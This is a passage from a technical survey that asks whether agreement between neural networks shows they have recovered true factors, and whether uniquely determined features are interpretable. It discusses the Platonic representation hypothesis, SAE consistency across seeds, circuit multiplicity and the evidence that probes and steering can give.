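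The theory leaves out training time and starting weights, so a theorem about the minimum applies equally to a loss that falls steadily and to one that stalls for most of a training run. Such a theorem also cannot explain *dimensional collapse*, in which a self-supervised network fails to learn some of the factors and uses only part of its representation. Reizinger and colleagues call for a broader theory that would cover training dynamics, finite samples and the influence of architecture, starting weights and optimisers. They call it *singular identifiability theory*, after singular learning theory, which extended the mathematics of learning to deal with peculiarities of neural networks such as their many symmetries. They present it as a research programme and have not yet proved results under that name.

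A theory of training could succeed where the present theorems fail, because it would have to show only that the solutions ordinary training reaches have equivalent representations. The existing definitions require this of every minimiser, including ones that gradient descent would never find, and the evolved skull network may well be one of these. The solutions that training reaches could be equivalent even when the full set of minimisers is highly varied. The greater agreement between wide networks is a hint that something like this happens, and explaining it would require an account of how width changes the solutions that training finds.

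## Does agreement between models show that they have found the truth?

Wider networks tend to agree more closely, even where no theorem requires it. This agreement is evidence for the second reading, but treating it as evidence for the first, that the models have found something real, requires further assumptions. The reverse inference, from the models having found something real to their agreement, is valid.

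### Recovery implies agreement, but not the reverse

Suppose two models each recover the true factors u(x) to within an error ε, after permitted transformations h and h′:

‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε and ‖h′∘f′ − u‖ ≤ ε.

By the triangle inequality, h∘f and h′∘f′ are at most 2ε apart. Comparing f with f′ directly requires undoing h, which can magnify the error. If h is a rotation, undoing it preserves distances, so the models agree to within 2ε. If h can be any invertible linear map, no single bound holds for every h. For example, if f gives positions in millimetres and u gives them in metres, undoing h turns a discrepancy of 2ε into one of 2,000ε. Nelson and colleagues therefore derive approximate agreement from approximate recovery only when the permitted transformations are bounded.

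Models can agree without having found the truth. Suppose several analysts fit straight lines by least squares to their own samples of y = x² plus noise, with x uniform on [0, 1]. As their samples grow, their slopes approach the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope approaches 1. The limiting line passes through the averages, x = 1/2 and y = 1/3, so it is y = x − 1/6. This line is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle. More data therefore brings the analysts' lines closer to each other, but doesn't remove these errors.

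Data from a different range would expose the problem. If x is uniform on [1, 2] instead, the best line is y = 3x − 13/6, whereas analysts who fit parabolas find y = x² on both intervals. Agreement between analysts is therefore much better evidence of truth when they sampled different ranges than when they sampled the same one.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and models learn to represent the world that casts them.

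Huh and colleagues measure agreement by finding the k nearest neighbours of each input in two representations and averaging the share of neighbours that the two have in common. This *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is 1 if the neighbours are always the same. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use captioned images from Wikipedia. The score is high if images that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model. Linear identifiability does not guarantee a high score, because a linear map can change which inputs are neighbours.

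In a comparison of 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets, the models that transferred well to more tasks were more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models, although they had been trained only on text. The language models that were more similar to a vision model tended to do better on common-sense and mathematics questions.

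Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- *Task generality*: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ.
- *Capacity*: if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to compute it.
- *Simplicity bias*: deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly.

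Capacity is the most direct link between agreement and truth. If data follow a parabola, analysts who can fit one will find it, and larger networks may likewise avoid errors that smaller ones make because their model class is too restricted. Simplicity bias could make models agree on a simple representation whether or not it is correct. Huh and colleagues suggest that reality may also be simple, if physicists are right that the laws of nature are, but simple laws can still produce data with complicated causes.

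### Co-occurrence in an idealised world

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about what models are converging to. They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of discrete events. Each kind of sensor turns every event into exactly one observation, and different events always yield different observations. A contrastive model then learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If the world is smooth enough, the best representation satisfies

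f(x_a)·f(x_b) = log [P(x_a | x_b) / P(x_a)] + c,

where P(x_a | x_b) is the probability of x_a near an occurrence of x_b, and c is a constant. The logarithm is known as the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). If umbrellas appear in 2% of observations overall but in 40% of those near rain, the PMI of umbrellas and rain is log 20, or about 3.

Now suppose that a camera and a written log both record the same events. Because each event has exactly one photograph and one description, the probabilities are the same for photographs as for descriptions, and so is the PMI. The two models therefore have the same dot products, apart from the constant. The squared distance between two representations is

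f(x_a)·f(x_a) + f(x_b)·f(x_b) − 2 f(x_a)·f(x_b),

in which the constant cancels. All distances are thus equal in the two models, and their representations match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift.

As an empirical check, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and separately by their representations in language models trained on text. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive similarities between colours.

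If the argument's assumptions hold, the models learn how often pairs of events occur together. This is a truth about the world, but a much more limited one than the first reading implies. Two worlds could have the same pairwise frequencies but differ in how often three events occur together, and the models' representations would be the same in both. The argument also doesn't show that any coordinate corresponds to a factor such as size or position. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be just a label that links observations, with no physical meaning.

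*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the argument makes the PMI identical across modalities by assuming a one-to-one sensor for each. Real photographs and captions do not carry the same information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as a sentence that is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. They suggest that the information shared by the models' inputs limits how much the models can agree. In support, they found that language models' representations of captions were more similar to vision models' representations when the captions were detailed than when they were short.

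Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that robotics has not shown the same convergence, and that specialised systems may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They add that researchers may make models alike by preferring designs that imitate people or suit the available hardware. The similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

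*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The modest version is that models converge on a shared statistical model of what generates their observations. The stronger version is that they increasingly recover the structure of reality, and this requires a criterion for what a representation is about. Without one, according to the paper, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of something real.

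### Shared data and shared objectives

Reizinger and colleagues point out that the evidence for the hypothesis compares learned representations only with each other. In their terms, the evidence concerns relative identifiability, whereas a claim about reality needs absolute identifiability. They think identifiability theory can explain part of the agreement, but the explanation relies on ingredients that the models share.

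Models may agree because their training objectives are similar. Contrastive learning, ordinary classification and DIET, in which each example is its own class, all minimise a form of cross-entropy, though they look like different methods. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that this is why Huh and colleagues saw similar representations across so many objectives. If they are right, the models in that comparison were less independent than the range of methods suggests.

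Another is the way people alter images to make positive pairs. Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues under which contrastive learning provably recovers only the factors that the alterations leave unchanged. If two laboratories both change the colours of their images, they may agree on a representation without colour, while a third that rotates its images and leaves the colours alone may get one with colour but without orientation. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that different alterations may lead to different "Platonic ideals". The first two laboratories would agree because they altered their images in the same way, even though the objects in them do have colours.

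Models trained on the same photographs can also learn different representations. Reizinger and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Ciernik and colleagues (2024) of contrastive, non-contrastive and supervised models trained on ImageNet. Many pairs of models from different categories had highly similar representations, but vision transformers were less similar. Architecture can therefore affect the representation even when the data are fixed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models converge on a single representation, unless these models had not yet reached it.

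### Correcting for width and depth

Part of the measured convergence may come from how similarity is measured. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a set of representations depends on the test inputs as well as the model, so a high similarity score does not reflect the model alone. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two further problems that both make larger models look more similar than they are.

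The first problem is that chance correlations in a finite sample can inflate a similarity score, as they can with MCC, and wider representations have more of them. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular score that compares all pairwise similarities at once. Its baseline, the score for two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d coordinates, grows roughly in proportion to d/n. The nearest-neighbour score has a baseline of k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width and is about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs.

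The second problem is that deeper models tend to get higher agreement scores by chance. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, and the maximum of many chance scores tends to be higher than the maximum of a few.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They pair each image with a random caption and repeat the whole analysis, including the search over layers. Many shuffles show what scores unrelated representations would get. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

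(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or 0 if the observed score s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, for instance, while a perfect score remains 1.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, as Huh and colleagues had done. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one representation can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

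The original trend in nearest neighbours is therefore not an artefact of width or depth. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. Even the distances between neighbours did not match after calibration. Gröger and colleagues describe the global trend as largely gone, though a correlation of 0.45 could still reflect a weaker trend.

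Calibration rules out only that two representations are unrelated. Any vision model that separates dogs from buildings will have some relation to any language model that separates the words for them, so a calibrated score above zero is far from enough to show that the two share a model of reality.

### From a thousand images to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how local the nearest-neighbour score is. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection. If it contains only a few cars, a car will have the same cars as neighbours in a vision model and a language model, because nothing else is closer. In a larger collection, its neighbours in the vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model might be captions that mention the same make.

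They tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 among 1,024 images to 0.008 among 15 million. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

A larger collection does not necessarily lower the score much. Chance agreement falls as the collection grows, but chance accounts for less than 0.01 of the original score, and pairs of models of the same modality kept a stable score when the collection grew in the same way. A score of 0.008 among 15 million images is still thousands of times what chance would produce, so the two models clearly have something in common. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree however large the collection was.

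When they kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection as the collection grew, the agreement remained stable. This suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. It also changes the meaning of Gröger and colleagues' result, because the "local" structure that survived their calibration came from a collection of only 1,024 images, where an image's ten nearest neighbours reveal little more than its category.

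Koepke and colleagues also found that alignment rises as language models improve, but that this trend levels off for recent models and is much weaker when the collection contains a million images. Allowing several valid captions per image lowered the alignment score too. More detailed captions did not produce fine-grained agreement, so the improvement Huh and colleagues saw with longer captions may not continue to full convergence.

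Broad categories could be real features of the world, since dogs differ from trucks in ways that affect both photographs and text. But people also choose what to photograph and how to describe it, so a category that matters to people would show up in both kinds of data even if it did not match a natural division. The agreement between vision and language models is compatible with either explanation.

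### Translating embeddings without matched texts

The evidence for fine-grained agreement is stronger when both models process text. Text-embedding models turn a passage into a vector so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that one can often translate vectors from one such model to another without any passages that both models have embedded.

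The vec2vec method trains a network to convert vectors from either model into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. The network is trained to produce vectors that other networks, trained to detect translations, cannot distinguish from real ones. It is also trained so that a vector translated to the other space and back returns to where it started, and so that translation preserves the dot products between vectors, and hence which passages are similar.

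In the main tests, Jha and colleagues trained the translator on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages, all from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then translated vectors of new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same passage. It did for 82% to 100% of passages across twenty translations between five models.

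Six of the twenty translations are uninformative because they are between models built on the same underlying network, BERT, and the vectors of these three models already matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other fourteen, untranslated vectors matched about 0% of the time, and vec2vec raised the match rate to at least 82%.

Jha and colleagues also report the cosine similarity between translated and real vectors, which can be high even when the translation is useless. The table compares vec2vec with optimal transport, a standard way to match two sets of points, on two pairs of models.

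| Translation | Passages | Method | Cosine similarity | Correct passage closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Queries and answers | vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | vec2vec | 0.74 | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | Queries and answers | vec2vec | 0.83 | 84% |
| GTR to E5 | Queries and answers | Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | vec2vec | 0.82 | 1% |

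The translators in the table had not seen medical records in training. For GTR to E5, the translated vectors of these records were almost as close to the real ones as before, but they could hardly ever be matched to the correct records. Medical records resemble each other more than general passages do, so telling them apart requires finer detail. As with images and captions, models can agree on coarse structure and still differ in the details.

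The success on general text is still striking, because two clouds of points cannot be matched if they are as symmetrical as a round Gaussian. The embeddings must therefore have a distinctive shape, similar in both models, that makes matching possible, much as the corners of a square reveal its axes in ICA.

Jha and colleagues present their result as support for a "strong" Platonic hypothesis. This hypothesis is stronger because it includes the claim that the translation can be learned without matched examples, but it covers only models with the same modality and objective. The result also does not show whether the shared structure is correct. If two models both placed sarcastic praise among sincere compliments, a translator would preserve the mistake. Jha and colleagues are most concerned that an attacker could extract private information from a stolen database of embeddings, which requires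 only that the models agree.

### Latent variables that two agents must share

Vec2vec is an empirical method with no guarantee of success. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be certain that its latent variable can be expressed in terms of another agent's. An agent here is anything with a probabilistic model, such as a scientist or a neural network.

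Suppose that both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. The first agent's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

Suppose the second agent's latent variables, M, also mediate between X₁ and X₂. Then Λ must be a function of M. By redundancy, Λ = a(X₁) = b(X₂) for some functions a and b. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so a(X₁) and b(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ, Λ is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if Λ is constant once M is known.

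In the simulated coin example, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio of a hidden mean μ to a standard deviation σ. Let X₁ and X₂ be two long series of tosses. The first agent's latent variable is the probability of heads, and the second agent's are μ and σ. Either series is enough to estimate the probability of heads almost exactly, and once that probability is known, one series gives no further information about the other. The probability of heads is therefore an approximate natural latent. The second agent can calculate it from μ/σ, but the first agent cannot calculate μ or σ from it.

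If both agents' variables are natural latents over the same two parts, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information and agree up to an invertible relabelling. Unlike linear identifiability, this guarantee doesn't depend on how a network turns its representation into probabilities. But it requires a variable that meets both conditions, and many pairs of observations have none. For example, the readings from two weather stations may share information about a storm, though neither station's readings are enough to determine it.

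*Natural Latents* states that these conditions are both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. It also suggests why real systems might learn such variables. A system with limited capacity that has to predict some observations from others should favour a compact variable that mediates between them, and a system that has to cope with missing inputs should favour information available from several sources. These intuitive arguments do not prove that a trained network will represent natural latents.

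The proof relies on the agents making the same predictions and does not require them to share a world. If both were given the same forged record of coin tosses, they could agree on a probability of heads that has nothing to do with the real coin. If their predictions are accurate, Λ describes a real regularity in X₁ and X₂, but it need not be the mechanism that produced them. The theorem gives precise conditions for translation between agents, but it does not establish that their predictions are accurate.

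### Telling the explanations apart

Agreement between models should increase our confidence more when their errors are independent than when they make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 49 of 58 cases, or about 84%. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time.

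Models trained on separate data should have more independent errors, but the data must differ in kind. Two random halves of the same web crawl are like two samples of x from [0, 1], which lead to the same wrong line. A better test would use data with different biases, like the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Huh and colleagues cite Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who moved in this direction by using a simple learned connection to join part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes. The combined network still performed well. However, people selected the photographs in both collections, so the two networks could still share a human bias. Data that nobody selected for human interest, such as recordings from automatic sensors, would allow a stricter test.

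Comparing models trained with different objectives would test the explanation that Reizinger and colleagues propose. A contrastive model and a classifier would be a poor pair, because both minimise cross-entropy. It would be better to compare either one with a model that fills in hidden parts of an image by minimising squared error. One observation by Huh and colleagues suggests that the objective matters. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, was more similar to language models than other vision models were, but became less similar after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. That training used different images as well as a different objective, so an experiment would need to vary the two separately.

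Neither test compares a representation with the truth. That comparison requires data with known factors, which the light tunnel built by Gamella and colleagues could provide. Researchers could train models with different objectives on its images and measure both how well the models agree and how well they recover the five settings. Quite possibly, all the models would represent the difference between the two filter angles but not the reflections that reveal each angle separately. The models would then agree almost perfectly, but researchers could not recover either filter's angle from their representations.

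## Is a uniquely determined feature one that people understand or the model uses?

Suppose that researchers train many models on images from the light tunnel, and every model learns a coordinate for the difference between the two filter angles. That coordinate would be reproducible, but it would not follow that a person could tell what it stood for, or that the models relied on it for their tasks. The third reading, on which learned features have a fixed meaning, can easily run together four properties:

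- A feature is *unique* if every equally good solution contains it, apart from permitted changes such as rescaling.
- A feature is *understandable* to someone who can match it to a concept of their own.
- A concept is *decodable* if a probe can compute it from the representation.
- A feature is *used* if changing it alters what the model goes on to compute.

Identifiability theorems concern only whether a feature is uniquely determined, not whether people understand it or the model uses it. People can understand a feature that responds to speech even if another, equally good autoencoder has no feature for speech alone. When Sevetlidis appended the domain label to an image classifier's representation, the domain could be decoded perfectly, but the classifier gave it no weight and so did not use it. A feature could also be unique and used but barely understandable, for example if every retrained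 copy of a language model relied on the same mixture of grammar and punctuation, for which nobody has a word.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how unique SAE features are in practice. They trained two SAEs on the activations of one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 atoms and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder's weights and the decoder's atoms, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

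By this criterion, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, two SAEs with about 131,000 atoms each shared 30%. The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly with more SAEs. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features are understandable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description predicted when the feature was active. Features shared by more SAEs scored better on average, but many unshared features also scored well. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside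 longer words, often in other languages. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would not have found the feature for country names.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training loss, which has many local optima. Their result shows that one cannot assume uniqueness in the SAEs that researchers train in practice. It does not refute the theorem that SAEs are nearly identifiable under certain conditions, because that theorem compares SAEs that reconstruct almost every input very accurately.

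### Can training make features more consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that much higher consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. If features match across runs, researchers can reuse the labels from one SAE in the next. Consistency also helps when someone trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the features. Outsiders can't check the explanations against the data, but they can at least learn whether the features recur across runs.

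The measure pairs the atoms of two SAEs and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, which keep only the k largest entries of each code, the average was about 0.80. This doesn't mean that 80% of features were shared. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the pairs would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Still, about 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so their SAEs seem more consistent than those of Paulo and Belrose. But their SAEs had half as many atoms, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Song and colleagues also tried many training settings and kept those with the highest consistency, so their score of 0.80 indicates what careful tuning can achieve, not what a typical SAE achieves.

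Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were among the most consistent, but Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than older designs that penalise the size of the code's entries, even at equal sparsity. The two experiments used different measures, models and tuning, and neither isolates the reason for the conflicting results.

Consistency also depends on how often a feature is active. In the TopK SAEs, the average cosine was 0.96 for the 33 most frequent features and 0.51 for the 127 rarest. The features of most interest to someone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour may therefore be the least reproducible.

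Song and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true features. The table gives the average cosine between learned and true features, and between features learned in different runs.

| True features | Atoms in the SAE | Match with the truth | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 atoms for 80 true features, each SAE recovers the true features almost completely, but the runs agree much less with one another. Comparing an SAE with the true features counts only the 80 best atoms, while comparing two runs counts all 160, including spare atoms that can duplicate true features in different ways. Runs with different seeds can therefore disagree even when true features exist, and the disagreement may only mean that the dictionary is too large.

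Song and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery when the true features are unknown. That inference is reasonable in their simulations, where a sparse dictionary generated the data. It is riskier for a language model, because SAEs trained with the same objective could agree on features that the objective favours, even if those are not the true ones.

The theoretical explanation for the SAE's success is also incomplete. It relies on a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary if the data contain a suitable set of k·C(d, k)² sparse codes, where d is the number of atoms and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For the smallest simulation, with d = 16 and k = 3, the theorem requires 940,800 codes. The SAE recovered the features from only 50,000 data points, so something besides the theorem must explain the result. For realistic dictionaries,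 the required number is vastly larger.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even perfect consistency between seeds would not determine how large the dictionary should be. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

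They tested completeness by stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE includes it twice. They applied this to eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms, and to two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

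To test whether the atoms of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on them. The second SAE expresses each atom as a combination of a few atoms of its own. It split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These parts resembled features of smaller SAEs.

Larger dictionaries might combine features in this way because training rewards sparsity. Suppose each input is a shape (circle, square or triangle) in a colour (red, green or blue). An SAE with six atoms can have one for each shape and one for each colour, and it needs two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine atoms can have one for each combination, so it needs only one atom per input, and training favours this sparser description.

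Retrained copies of the smaller SAE might all learn the six separate features, and copies of the larger one might all learn the nine combinations. Each dictionary would then be unique for its size, and a theorem that compares copies of equal size could hold for both. But the theorem would not determine whether "blue" or "blue square" is the basic unit. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective, and they recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand. The second SAE cannot determine the basic unit either, because someone must choose its size too.

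### How many explanations fit one small network?

Some researchers look for *circuits*, subsets of a network's neurons and connections that carry out a particular computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one circuit with one interpretation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits.

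They ran each circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of the inputs, A + B, so it is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if one of them is 1, and 2 if both are. If a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B". With a cut-off of 1.5, it computes "A and B". On average, each perfect circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

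A stricter approach starts from a candidate algorithm. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researcher changes an intermediate step of the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks that the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found that both passed perfectly, with 159 ways to locate them in the network.

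There is somewhat less variety than these totals imply, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. But two different algorithms passed the test, however the explanations are counted.

When the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, but it fell as the network learned more logic gates at once, up to four. This is consistent with the idea that a greater variety of tasks leaves less freedom, so toy networks with one task may overstate the problem for language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

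### Concepts belong to particular people

A uniquely determined feature may not be one that people understand, because uniqueness is a relation between solutions, while understanding also depends on the person. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define an interpretable representation as one that lets a machine communicate with a specific human. They note that the concept "intraepithelial" in a medical explanation may be essential for a doctor but gibberish to a patient.

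The example implies that no theorem about the model alone can establish interpretability, because whether a feature is understood also depends on the person looking at it. The doctor and the patient look at the same model, with the same equivalence class, but only one of them understands the feature.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso therefore require *alignment* between the model's representation and the concepts of the person who receives the explanation, which is a stronger requirement than disentanglement. For example, a representation might be perfectly disentangled with respect to red, green and blue light, with a separate coordinate for the amount of each. Someone who describes colours as warm or cool and light or dark would find no coordinate that matches any of these words.

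Training with human labels does not guarantee that a coordinate matches the reader's concept. The labellers may use a word differently from the person who reads the explanation. Information about one concept can also leak into the coordinate for another, and accuracy on the labels may not reveal this. For example, a coordinate could predict "car" correctly but also vary with the car's colour, which would mislead someone who reads it as the model's confidence that there is a car.

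The uniqueness guarantee from an identifiability theorem can justify reusing a feature's label in a retrained copy of a model. A person must first have checked by other means that the feature matches their concept in the original model.

### Good descriptions of random networks

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe them, as Paulo and Belrose did. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether high scores for such descriptions show that a network has learned something. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

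For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features. It then received texts with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The scores then fell nearly to chance.

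The control suggests an explanation. Even a random network gives the same word a similar internal pattern each time it occurs, and an SAE can turn that pattern into a feature. A description such as "active on the word 'court'" is then accurate and easy to check, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Consistent with this, the features of random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the description score did not reflect this difference.

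Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs, and they don't claim that the features of trained networks are meaningless. Their result means that a good description of a feature is weak evidence that training produced it. Consistency between seeds would not provide the missing evidence, because it also depends only on the activations. If two SAEs for a random network both had a feature for "court", that feature would be reproducible and understandable, even though the network had learned nothing.

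### What probes and steering show

Whether a model uses a feature is a causal question. Suppose a model represents each film review by two coordinates, sentiment and length, and outputs the first as its rating. A probe can decode length perfectly from the second coordinate, but changing that coordinate never changes the rating, so the model does not use length. If long reviews tended to be negative, a probe could predict length better than chance from the first coordinate alone.

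A failed probe is not conclusive either. A linear probe cannot detect whether the two inputs of an XOR network differ, even though the network goes on to compute this from them.

Steering changes the representation, so it can reveal effects that a probe can't, but it doesn't necessarily show which concept produced them. Suppose the average representation is (−1, 2) for long reviews and (1, −2) for short ones. A researcher who subtracts the second from the first gets the vector (−2, 4) and might call it "length". Adding this vector lowers the rating by 2, but the whole effect comes from sentiment, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model penalises long reviews. Comparing long and short reviews with the same sentiment would give (0, 4), which has no effect on the rating.

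Joshi, Mueller and colleagues organise such cases with Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. If a probe predicts from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, this supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from those activations. If changing the activations makes refusals more common, this supports a claim about the effect of that change on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways might also produce refusals. To claim that a particular harmful reply would have been a refusal if one activation had been different, the researcher must also specify what else stays fixed.

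*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends testing whether an SAE feature is necessary, sufficient and specific. A feature is necessary if removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, sufficient if activating it on its own produces the corresponding behaviour, and specific if its effects match its concept and no others. In the review example, the vector (−2, 4) is sufficient to lower the rating but not specific to length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also advises researchers to report how stable SAE features are across seeds and to present them as one valid decomposition among several.

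### Measuring how researchers word their claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also used the ladder to assess 186 claims in interpretability papers. They gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its language. "Is decodable from" counts as association and "causally affects" as intervention, while "encodes" and "the circuit" belong on the top rung. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had language on a higher rung than the method, so they could be read as saying more than the evidence supports. The most common mismatch was an intervention described in terms of a complete mechanism. In 12.4% of claims the gap was two rungs, as when researchers use a probe and conclude that the model "encodes" something.

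Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations with human oversight, and seven language models, including another run of Opus, then classified the same claims independently. Agreement on the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the rung of the wording for only about a third of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across models, and Opus found a gap in only 42% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt. The figure of about half is therefore a rough estimate.

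The scale also treats "encodes" inconsistently with the rest of the paper. The codebook puts the word on the top rung, but the paper's checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. If many interpretability researchers use the word in that weaker sense, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, some of the measured gaps disappear. When they reclassified the claims whose gap depended only on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. The study is good evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, but much weaker evidence about how often researchers overclaim.

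### Is uniqueness even necessary?

A defender of the third reading can accept all of this and reply that uniqueness is necessary for meaning, though not sufficient. Someone still has to match a feature to a human concept and test whether the model uses it. But if an equally good solution mixes that feature with another, there is no fixed feature to match or test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make a similar argument, and they treat whether a feature is meaningful as an empirical question.

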